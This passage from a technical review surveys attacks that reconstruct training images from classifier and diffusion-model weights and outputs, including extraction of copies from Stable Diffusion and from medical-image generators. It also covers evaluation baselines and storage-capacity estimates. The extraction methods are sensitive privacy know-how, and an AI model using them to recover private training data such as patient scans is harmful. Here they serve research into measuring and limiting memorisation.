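A second attack searched for images that would produce the known weights if used to train a network. For a network with one hidden layer, starting the search from random images produced pictures that looked like noise, yet the squared difference between the resulting weights and the real ones was only 0.00006. Starting from the true training images gave a larger difference, 0.0017. A close match to the weights therefore did not show that a reconstruction was correct, as one would expect when the equations have several solutions.

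Runkel and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. That may hold for a single picture, but an attacker can run the search many times and look for clusters of similar results, as Oz and colleagues did. Even then, a cluster could represent a typical picture of its class, like those that model inversion returns, rather than a training image.

Checking the pictures with another classifier doesn't solve the problem. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) examined pictures that the PLGMI attack produced from a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, and kept those that did not look like the intended person. A second network trained on the same faces still classified 97.55 percent of them as that person. When ordinary photographs of unrelated people were given random names, the second network matched 0 percent of them to those names. The attack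 had produced patterns that both networks classified as the intended person, although the face was wrong.

Some papers that attack larger training sets claim only to recover images similar to the training images. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (Suhail and Sethi, 2024) trains a generator to make images that the classifier labels confidently, even after small changes to the pixels. *Network Inversion for Extreme-Case Training-Like Data Reconstruction* reports that images made this way have high similarity to training samples, as measured by SSIM. KEDMI's scores on digits show why the generated images should also be compared with images from outside the training set.

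### A fair comparison across training set sizes

A sound test needs a baseline for chance matches. One way to get it is to mix the n training images with n unseen images of the same classes and find each reconstruction's nearest match in the mixture. If the reconstructions don't depend on particular training images, about half of the matches will be training images for any n. If a share g of the reconstructions are genuine and always match their originals, the expected share of matches in the training set is g + (1 − g)/2. A result of 60 percent would suggest that about 20 percent of the reconstructions are genuine.

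The unseen images must not include near-copies of training images, which would make real reconstructions look like chance matches. Becker and colleagues note that CIFAR-100 has many duplicates between its training and test sets. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average, so a training set with 20 of each person leaves few unseen photographs for the baseline.

The average picture of a class is another useful baseline. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a PSNR of 12.4 decibels for the pictures from one inversion attack and 12.6 for the average of each class. The attack's pictures thus scored slightly worse than a picture with no information about the individual image.

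*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which discusses reconstructing images from brain activity, recommends the harder test of picking the true image out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction should succeed about 90 percent of the time, and a spurious one about 1 percent. The similarity measure has to be independent of the features used to make the reconstruction. In one case, choosing between two images with a measure based on the same features was about 75 percent accurate, although pixel similarity was close to chance.

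The attacker must also choose the final pictures without using the training set, though researchers can use it afterwards to score them.

Both the number and the share of training images recovered should then be based on the count of distinct images that pass a quality threshold, minus the number of matches expected by chance.

Finally, the test should separate the effect of more training images from the effect of more images per class. Wen and colleagues always used the same 1,000 people, so every increase in n also added photographs of each person. CelebA has enough people to compare a training set of 1,000 people with one of 10,000, using one photograph of each person in both. This would raise n tenfold, although the network would need a larger output layer for the larger set.

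## Image generators: from copying the training set to producing new images

An image generator can reproduce a stored training image in its output, so a researcher can look for copies without solving any equations. Generators trained on a few hundred images mostly produce copies, but those with the same architecture trained on tens of thousands almost never do. Either the larger training set exceeds what the network can store, or the network needs to train longer on it before copying starts.

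### Autoencoders that return to their training images

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output the image it receives. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained large autoencoders on small sets of images until the error was below 10⁻⁸, and fed each output back in as the next input. After enough rounds, many damaged training images turned back into the originals. This happened because the training images had become attractors, which means that the network leaves them unchanged and shrinks any small difference from them, so nearby images move towards them with every round.

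An autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 neurons stored all 500 of its training photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels, as attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also started from 40,000 photographs outside the training set and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training images. An attacker could therefore have recovered training photographs by starting from noise. If the layers are fully connected, this network has about 35 million weights, or 5.6 for each of the 6.1 million pixel values in the training set. Other autoencoders stored 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images and 2,000 handwritten digits.

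Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with different layouts on 100 digits. The number of weights was a poor guide to how many digits a network stored. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 803,000 weights stored none, while one with 31 hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 692,000 weights stored 92. These experiments didn't train one architecture on more and more images.

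The smaller layout did, however, have enough capacity to store the digits. When trained to output the next digit in a fixed sequence, instead of the digit it was given, it could replay all 100 in order. An architecture that fails to store images as attractors may therefore be able to store them in another form.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that a network can reproduce a training image perfectly without making it an attractor. Whether the image becomes an attractor depends on which of the many possible solutions training finds. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) later showed in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* that infinitely wide autoencoders can have several training examples as attractors under certain conditions.

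### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

Research on copying has since moved mostly to diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. During training, the network learns to estimate a clean training image from a copy with random noise added. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean image and removes a little of the noise.

The training objective is the average squared error of these estimates, and Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive the function that minimises it exactly. Suppose y is a training image plus noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate is a weighted average of all the training images,

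f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²)),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Training images close to y get more weight. As the noise shrinks, the nearest one gets almost all of it, so the process ends on a training image.

The best estimate can depend almost entirely on one training image even when the picture would look like pure noise to a person. Suppose two training photographs differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The wrong photograph typically gets only about 10⁻²⁷ times the weight of the right one. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), the exact optimum keeps copying training images unless their number, n, grows exponentially with the data's dimension, d.

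This formula contains every training image, as do the kernel models that Barzilai and colleagues attacked. A network with a fixed number of weights can only approximate it. A diffusion model that produces new images has not reached the optimum of its training objective.

### How copying fades as the training set grows

Gu and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes and generated 10,000 images from each. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This threshold agrees well with human judgement, but it misses copies of images that appear more than once in the training set, because such a copy is equally close to its two nearest training images.

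After 40,000 passes through the training set, about 92 percent of the generated images were copies with 1,000 training images, 61 percent with 2,000, and about 10 percent with 5,000. In shorter runs of 4,000 passes, the share stayed close to zero with 10,000 and 20,000 training images, and was zero with the full 50,000. These figures are shares of the generated images, not of the training set, so many of the copies could be of the same few training images.

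To compare different models, Gu and colleagues estimated the largest training set for which at least 90 percent of the output was copies. They also shrank the images and trained the same architecture on them:

| Image size | Values per image (d) | Largest set copied (n) | Pixel values in that set (dn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3.1 million |
| 16 by 16 | 768 | slightly over 4,000 | 3.1 million |
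| 8 by 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |

From the first row to the second, d falls to a quarter and n roughly quadruples, as expected if the network could hold a fixed number of pixel values. From the second row to the third, d again falls to a quarter but n only doubles, so something besides the number of pixel values matters.

The number of parameters also only partly explains how large a training set the network can copy. Making the network 2.5 times wider, with 219 million parameters, raised the largest set it copied from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Making it six times deeper instead, with 138 million parameters, left the largest set between 1,000 and 2,000 images.

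Weak weight decay made little difference to the generators, but a strong penalty cut the share of copies from 92 to 14 percent with 1,000 training images, and from 61 to 0.03 percent with 2,000. In Buzaglo and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, certain strengths of weight decay made more images recoverable.

When a large generator is fine-tuned, copying declines similarly as the training set grows, but at smaller set sizes. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network on photographs of ten kinds of object, giving every photograph the same caption. The share of copies was 22 percent with 400 photographs, 2.9 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 2,000. When the captions named the object, the shares were 47, 11 and 0.2 percent. They found no copies at any of these sizes when they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights,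 with the fewest such weights they tried.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also found that larger networks switch from copying training images to producing new ones at larger training set sizes, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. Near the switch, the models also produce stable outputs that match no training image, which researchers on associative memory call spurious patterns. These become common as copying starts to decline and disappear once the models produce mostly new images.

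A diffusion model that copies its training images still differs from the exact optimum. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compares a model trained on 1,000 images, whose output was 92.2 percent copies, with one trained on 50,000, which produced none. The exact optimum copies over a wide range of noise levels, whereas the copying model copies mainly at intermediate levels. Swapping the two models only at intermediate levels reversed their behaviour. Information about particular images therefore seems to have most of its effect midway through generation.

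### Two networks with no training images in common

A generated image can count as new by the distance test and still depend heavily on a few training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test. They trained two networks with the same architecture on separate sets of face photographs and generated an image from each, starting from the same noise. If the two images match, they can't be copies of photographs that only one network was trained on.

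When two networks were trained on different sets of 1 to 100 photographs, each reproduced images from its own set, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 photographs per network, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the photographs in either set.

The networks' accuracy at removing noise changed in the same way. As n grew, they became worse at removing noise from their own training images and better at removing it from new images of faces. By n = 100,000, they were equally accurate on both at every noise level.

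Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to such networks' built-in tendency to remove noise by representing the picture with wave-like patterns that follow its outlines, which suits photographs. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of this tendency in convolutional networks, but not in transformers, which many newer generators use. The tendency helps explain why the networks learn good general rules from 100,000 images, but not why they stop copying.

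### More images, later copying

Bonnaire and colleagues tracked copying during training instead of measuring it only at the end. They trained a 4-million-parameter U-Net, a convolutional network that most of these studies use, on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The network began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. That is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images and almost 10 million for 32,768.

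Between these two times, the network produces good new images, even if it would later copy training images. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before the images became good.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that copying in a much larger network was also delayed in proportion to the size of the training set. They trained a network with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Even with the largest set, the network had about 10 parameters per pixel value, so it had plenty of parameters. With the smaller sets, all the generated images were copies by the end of training, compared with only 1 percent with the largest set. When they stopped training on the largest set just before copying began, the network produced good images and no copies.

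They also repeated the test with a separate training set of 2,048 faces for each network. Early in training, the two networks produced nearly identical images. Their outputs diverged only when the networks began copying, and each then moved towards its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had compared networks only at the end of training, so their result for small training sets may depend on how long they trained the networks.

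Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a model based on kernel regression. To copy its training images, a network has to learn a small correction around each one that moves nearby noisy pictures towards it. Each correction affects only the region around one image, which is 1/n of the training data, so gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to 1/n and the time needed grows in proportion to n. The general features of faces appear in all the images, so learning them takes about the same time whatever n is.

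The number of steps before copying was still proportional to n when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set for every step. They did this to rule out a simpler explanation, that copying starts later with larger training sets because each image comes up less often. Doubling the training set halves how often each image comes up when batches have a fixed size, but not when every step uses the entire set.

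*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, by Marion and Wu (2026), confirms the proportional delay on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, but its results on batch size fit the repetition account better. With batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps before copying began, so copying started after about the same number of passes through the data. Favero and colleagues report that batch size had almost no effect on the number of steps. These results are hard to reconcile unless batch size matters only when batches are small.

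Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large-scale generators don't copy because their developers stop training long before copying would begin. They found that larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before copying began, which doesn't fit the idea that a generator produces new images only when it is too small to copy. However, their argument extrapolates from thousands of images to many millions, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may not hold at larger scales.

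Because of the delay, the measured location of the switch also depends on how long the networks are trained. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of new images rises from 34 percent at n = 512 to 100 percent at n = 1,024 for one network, and from 17 to 84 percent for a larger one. The amount of training was the same at every n, so the networks went through the smaller sets many more times. The paper notes that the location of the switch partly reflects this choice.

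### Whether there is also a size limit

Delay alone doesn't seem to explain the results of Gu and colleagues. If the batch size is fixed and the delay is proportional to n, copying starts after the same number of passes for every training set. They kept the number of passes equal, but copying still fell as n grew. They saw noticeable copying within 4,000 passes with 2,000 training images, but none after 12,000 passes with 50,000. Part of the reason may be that copying also spreads more slowly in larger sets after it begins, which Marion and Wu found even after adjusting for the later start.

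Bonnaire and colleagues expect that beyond some training set size, a given network will never copy its training images, because it can't represent a separate correction around every image. In *Denoising score matching with random features*, George, Veiga and Macris (2025) had already found such a limit for a random features version of a diffusion model, with Gaussian data in place of photographs. A model with m neurons has dm trained weights, one per neuron for each of the d output values. The limit is n = m, where n is the number of training examples. At that point the number of trained weights equals dn, the same threshold as in Iurada and colleagues' models.

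Nobody has directly measured how large a training set must be for a U-Net to produce no copies however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues found the smallest training set that produced no copies after a certain amount of training, then repeated this with three and eight times as much training. The required size increased each time. They expect it to level off eventually, but their training runs were too short to show this.

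*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a network with too few weights to store all its training images might stop storing them, rather than store as many as it can. The paper compares the training loss of a model that has learned the general pattern with that of one that memorises only some of the images. Learning the general pattern gives the lower loss until the model reaches a critical size, above which memorising does. In the experiments, trained models switched from producing new images to producing copies near that size. If the same holds when the model size is fixed and the training set grows, the number of stored images could fall, as well as their share of the training set.

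*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) addresses why copying stops at a few thousand training images, when a model at the exact optimum would stop only with exponentially many. To copy, a model must in effect guess which training image lies under the noise. If it can use only limited information about the noisy picture, several training images remain plausible. Adding more images makes the guess harder, and the model starts producing new images instead of copying.

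An experiment with meaningless labels provides the strongest evidence against a simple limit on storage. Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images its own label, which the network received along with the noisy image. More than 65 percent of the images it generated were copies of training images, while the network without labels produced none. If the researchers chose the labels evenly, supplying the right labels could retrieve roughly 32,500 different training images.

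The network without labels has about 56 million parameters, or 0.36 per pixel value in the training set. The network with labels has a slightly different architecture because it needs some extra weights to process the labels. An attacker who counted one equation per parameter would have expected reconstruction to fail at this size, because there are fewer equations than unknown pixel values. However, a copy can be recognisable even if some of its 3,072 values are inexact.

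The labels tell the network which image to return, so it no longer has to work that out from the noisy picture. The absence of copies at n = 50,000 therefore doesn't mean that a network of about this size can't store recognisable versions of most of the images. But the network without labels may not have stored them, because labels change what the network learns as well as how images are retrieved from it.

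### Copies from released systems, and the role of duplicates

Stable Diffusion was the first widely available system on which researchers tested this at scale. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked a version with 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, or fewer than six parameters per image. Each image has 786,432 pixel values, so if copying depended only on these averages, the model should not have copied any images.

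They focused on images that appear many times in the training set, because these are far more likely to be copied. For each caption, they generated 500 pictures and looked for at least 10 that were nearly the same. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), this method produced 94 confirmed training images, or 109 when people also judged the matches by eye. Gu and colleagues put the number of generated pictures at 175 million, which would mean 350,000 captions. The attack therefore succeeded for about one caption in 3,700, even among heavily duplicated images.

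The theory of Favero and colleagues suggests why duplicates matter so much. An image that appears k times in a training set of n images makes up k/n of the data instead of 1/n. The network should therefore learn the correction around it about k times sooner, as if the set had only n/k images. By this reasoning, an image with 1,000 copies in a set of 160 million is like a single image in a set of 160,000, so the risk of reconstruction can vary widely between images in the same training set.

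Removing duplicates before training reduces copying, as the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports, but doesn't eliminate it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from several systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some of the copies came from systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Many of these were what Webster calls template verbatims, in which most of the picture matches a training image but some part varies. Searches for exact duplicates and tests that compare whole images can both miss groups of such pictures.

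*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds a similar effect of frequency in artificial data built from rules, where the models memorised examples of the most common rule first. The smallest models produced few complete copies but still copied parts of their training examples, so counting only complete copies would understate what they had stored. In classifiers, by contrast, Haim and colleagues recovered images near the decision boundary, which are often not typical of their class.

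Rare copies are also easy to miss. Carlini and colleagues extracted 1,280 different training images from several diffusion models trained on different parts of CIFAR-10. Gu and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that individual types of model yielded 200 to 300 training images from about a million generated pictures. If each training image turned up once, that would be one copy in about 4,000 pictures, or about 0.025 percent. A test of 10,000 generated pictures could easily produce a result that looks like zero.

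### Generators trained on medical images

Hospitals may want to share artificial scans instead of real ones to protect their patients, but their training sets are often small enough that copying is likely. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (Akbar et al., 2023) found more copying in a generator trained on brain scans from 313 people than in one trained on scans from 1,195. It found the same pattern for chest X-rays. The brain generators used two-dimensional slices of three-dimensional scans, and neighbouring slices from one person look much alike, so the number of images overstates how varied the training set is.

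Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, counted how many different training images appeared among the generated ones. This is closer to the counts for classifiers than the share of copies in the output. They used a separate network to detect copies, including rotated or flipped ones. When they kept the number of passes through the data the same for every training set, they got these results:

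| Type of image | Training images (n) | Training images copied | Share of the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 143 | 14.3% |
| Brain MRI | 2,000 | 255 | 12.8% |
| Brain MRI | 5,000 | 368 | 7.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 5,000 | about 2,700 | 54% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | about 3,300 | 33% |
| Chest X-ray | 20,000 | about 3,500 | 17.7% |

As the training set grows, the share of training images that can be reconstructed falls but their number rises, as in some rows of Buzaglo and colleagues' grid. For the X-rays, the number nearly levels off, which would fit a network with a roughly fixed capacity.

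The number of images a generator copies depends partly on how long it trains. Dar and colleagues also trained generators for a fixed number of steps, so that each image in a larger set came up less often. The generator then copied 5.7 percent of the largest X-ray set, or about 1,100 images, instead of 17.7 percent, or about 3,500. For the largest MRI set, the share fell from 7.4 to 4.2 percent. A generator's apparent capacity is therefore partly a result of its training length.

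Chance matches may also account for some of the rise in the number of copies. Dar and colleagues normally generated as many images as there were training images, so a larger training set also meant more generated images that could match by chance. When they tested the detector on X-rays from outside the training set, it wrongly flagged 3.8 percent as copied with a pool of 5,000 generated images and 9.5 percent with a pool of 20,000.

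At the second rate, up to 1,900 of the 3,500 matches in the last row could be false. The error rate in that experiment was probably lower, because only 5.7 percent of the training images in total were reported as copied when the generator was trained for a fixed number of steps. But even a 5 percent error rate would add nearly 1,000 false matches at n = 20,000. Subtracting these and the smaller number at n = 5,000 would leave about 2,500 X-rays at each size.

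## How many bits a network can store about its training examples

The weights of a trained network take up a fixed number of bits, so they can hold only a limited amount of information about the training images. This limits how much any attack can recover from the weights, and researchers can compare the limit with what they have recovered so far.

### The limit from the size of the weights

If each of the p weights is a number with b bits, the weights can take at most 2^(pb) different combinations of values. An attacker who has nothing else can therefore arrive at no more than 2^(pb) different training sets. Each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 8 bits, which makes 2^(8dn) possible lists of n images. An attack that always recovered the exact images, whatever they were, would need pb to be at least 8dn. (The order of the images doesn't matter, but for a set of 5,000 this lowers the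 requirement by only about two images' worth of bits.)

The animals-and-vehicles classifier has 4,074,000 weights, which hold about 130 million bits when stored as 32-bit numbers. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, so the weights could specify at most about 5,300 arbitrary images. The limit is higher for an attacker who knows what photographs look like, because the weights then only have to distinguish between plausible images. Knowing the starting weights doesn't raise the limit, because they contain no information about the images.

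Because of this argument, Iurada and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that full reconstruction from the weights alone is impossible when p is far below dn. The counting is simple for exact copies of arbitrary images, but a proof would also have to cover photographs, which contain a lot of redundancy, and approximate copies. The argument also applies to the training set as a whole, so a network too small to store every image could still store a few in full, such as outliers.

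### Labels need far fewer bits than images

Older work on storage capacity asks how many labels a network can fit. The classic case is the perceptron, a single neuron that assigns an input to one of two classes according to the sign of a weighted sum. Thomas Cover, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), counted the ways in which a perceptron with p weights can label n points, assuming that the points have no special alignment:

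C(n, p) = 2 Σₖ (n − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to p − 1.

For n up to p, this number equals 2ⁿ, so the perceptron can produce every possible labelling. At n = 2p it can produce exactly half of them, and for large p the fraction drops from nearly all to nearly none around n = 2p. A perceptron can therefore fit random labels for about two examples per weight.

Elizabeth Gardner, in *The Space of Interactions in Neural Network Models* (1988), used methods from statistical physics to calculate the capacity when every example must also lie at least a margin κ from the boundary. The number of examples per weight is then

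1 / ((1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. This gives 2 for κ = 0. For κ = 1, which requires every output to be at least as large as a typical output for a random input, it gives 0.52.

A perceptron for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, so it could fit random labels for about 6,144 random images. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its weights hold 98,304 bits, exactly enough for four uncompressed images. It could therefore fit labels for about 1,500 times as many images as it could store.

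Deep networks can fit labels with even fewer weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that about √n weights are enough for n labelled examples, apart from logarithmic factors, if no two examples are too close together. (The network also needs at least d weights to read an input of d numbers.) The proof constructs such a network by hand. Its first layers turn each image into a single whole number. For 500 CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1 and a distance of at least 1 between any two images, this number takes about 34 bits. A few weights with very many binary digits store a table of these numbers and the matching labels. To classify an image, the network computes its number, unpacks part of the table and reads off the label.

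Someone who found the table would learn one number per image, which gives one equation for 3,072 unknown pixel values. The network labels every image correctly but stores almost nothing about what the images look like.

The construction uses fewer weights, but each weight needs about √n bits, so the total number of bits still grows roughly in proportion to n. Vardi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because p weights of b bits each can fit arbitrary labels for at most pb + p log p examples, up to a constant factor. Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato's *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) gives a similar square-root result for transformers and also estimates a model's total size by multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight.

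Recognising training images takes more information than labelling them, but usually still far less than storing them. *Déjà Vu* (2018) describes convolutional networks trained to output 1 for a chosen set of n images and 0 for all others in a collection of N. To record which images belong to the set, a network needs

log₂(N choose n) ≈ n log₂(N/n) + 1.44n bits.

Picking out 500 images from a collection of 50,000 takes about 4,000 bits, or 8 per image. If the collection contained every possible 32 by 32 picture, the same formula would give nearly 24,576 bits per image. A network that could distinguish its training images from every other possible picture would therefore have to contain all the information in them. This fits Levi's result that a sufficiently reliable membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack.

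### Measuring storage with random text

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measures how much information language models store about their training examples. It separates what a model has learned about text in general from unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset beyond those general patterns. The two are hard to tell apart with ordinary text, because a model that predicts a sentence well may have stored that sentence or may have learned general patterns of the language.

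They avoided this problem by training on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. Since no string helps to predict another, a model can do better than guessing only on strings it has stored.

A language model assigns a probability to every string, and a standard compression method can use these probabilities to encode a string x in ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, write the number of memorised bits as

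m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)).

If the model has stored the string perfectly, it assigns the string a probability of nearly 1, so ℓ(x) is close to zero and m(x) is close to 704.

When Morris and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more and more strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then reached a plateau, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit training raised the plateau only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorisation.

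Tan and colleagues confirmed the plateau. When they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter. They also trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter with 197,000 weights gave these results:

| Strings in the training set (n) | Bits in the training set | Bits stored | Bits stored per string (of 704) |
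| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 1.4 million | 620,000 | 303 |
| 4,096 | 2.9 million | 620,000 | 151 |
| 8,192 | 5.8 million | 653,000 | 80 |

The total number of stored bits hardly changes, while the average per string falls by almost half each time the training set doubles. If images behaved the same way, the number of good reconstructions could fall as the training set grew, even if the total storage stayed constant. For example, if the bits were spread evenly and a string counted as recovered only when the network had stored at least 200 of its bits, every string in the first row would be recovered, but none in the second.

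The total amount stored can also fall. Tan and colleagues found that when the training set was several times larger than an adapter could hold, the adapter sometimes stored nothing measurable by the end of training. Its capacity hadn't changed, so training must have failed to use it. With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found instead that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to generalise and its unintended memorisation decreased.

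### How the figure depends on the task and the training

The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on how long it is trained and where its weights are placed. The 2.2-million-parameter model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. An adapter with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when attached to the model's feed-forward layers, while one of about the same size attached to its attention layers stored 2.03.

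Such a measurement can greatly underestimate how much the weights can store. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a model with random weights and measured only 0.71 bits per weight. The random model's outputs were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent, however much the adapter had stored. When they added a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the measurement rose to 3.23 bits per weight.

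Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, criticise earlier measurements, including those of Morris and colleagues, for trying too few training settings. They also point out that with a fixed batch size and number of steps, a model sees each example less often when the training set is larger. In measurements by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, language models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. Part of a decline as n grows could therefore come from too little training. That can't explain the decline in Buzaglo and colleagues' grid of small classifiers, which were trained on every image in every update.

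Basareh and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showed them every fact at every step for up to 40,000 steps, and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. Counting every parameter, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets. They also report that the number of facts grows exponentially with the model's width. This doesn't contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter, because their formula leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of trained numbers for every entity. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts containing about 700,000 bits, and the smallest successful model had 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing all the facts in those parameters would take about 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information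 must be in the table.

A network also takes longer to store its data when the data would fill more of its capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and measured a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. A model needed roughly 12e^(11.1f) passes through the data to fit the labels, where f is the share of its capacity that the data would fill. That is about 37 passes to fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. If every model is trained for the same number of passes, storage could therefore fail well below capacity.

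*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) provides the closest measurement for an image classifier. Cheng generated pictures of random coloured rectangles and circles, gave them random labels and trained a vision model on them until it stored no more. The model stored 1.0 bit per parameter, and a time-series model stored 1.7. Both figures are far below the ceiling of 16 bits per parameter set by the 16-bit weights. Cheng suggests that better synthetic data might make the models store more. The vision model's figure counts only information about labels, because the model never had to output a picture.

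| Measurement | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit training | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Cheng, time series | Random numerical targets | 1.7 |
| Cheng, images | Random labels | 1.0 |
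| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

All of these networks trained on random data and had nothing else to learn. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that ordinary language models have orders of magnitude less memory left for random facts than their number of parameters suggests, because regularisation limits memorisation and general knowledge takes up much of the capacity. An image classifier trained on real photographs may similarly use much of its capacity for features that many images share.

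### The nearest equivalent for image generators

A language model has to predict its training strings, so its outputs show how much of them it has stored. Among image models, generators are the closest equivalent. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models with the same architecture on different random selections of photographs. They then estimated how much a generated image reveals about which model, and so which training set, it came from, a quantity they call model information. They used four network sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, and between 10 and 100,000 training images.

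For each network size, model information stayed near its maximum for small training sets, fell around a critical size, and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/n. Pai and colleagues derive this shape from a simple case in which the data are d independent Gaussian numbers and the model learns only how they vary together. With fewer than d examples, the model's outputs can vary only in directions the training examples span, so they reveal the training set. Once there are more than d examples, the outputs cover every direction, and model information falls as d²/(4n).

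The change happens abruptly at n = d in this simple case, but in the real generators it was spread over more than a tenfold range of n. Pai and colleagues explain the wider range by assuming that the model stops memorising different parts of the data at different training set sizes.

The critical size grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. The number of parameters usually grows at least as fast as the square of the width, so we would expect the critical size to grow faster if networks stored a fixed number of bits per parameter. But model information doesn't measure capacity, because a generator that copied the same training image every time would reveal a great deal about its training set while storing only one image.

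Theory also gives a reason to expect a limit on how many training images a generator of a given size can copy. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye et al., 2026) proves that a network must grow with the number of training images to implement the exact optimum of the training objective, which copies those images. A network that has learned the true distribution of the data can be smaller.

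### Three estimates for one classifier

The animals-and-vehicles classifier has 4,074,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would store 14.7 million bits, or about 600 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the bits of 32-bit weights | 32 | 5,305 |
| One equation per weight | 8 | 1,326 |
| Morris and colleagues' figure for random text | 3.6 | 597 |
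| Good reconstructions from a network trained on 500 images | 0.24 | 40 |

The equation count estimates when the equations could have a unique solution. It matches each weight with one 8-bit pixel value, which amounts to 8 bits per parameter. But it treats both as exact real numbers and doesn't account for how precisely the weights record information, so a weight could in practice contribute much more or much less than 8 bits.

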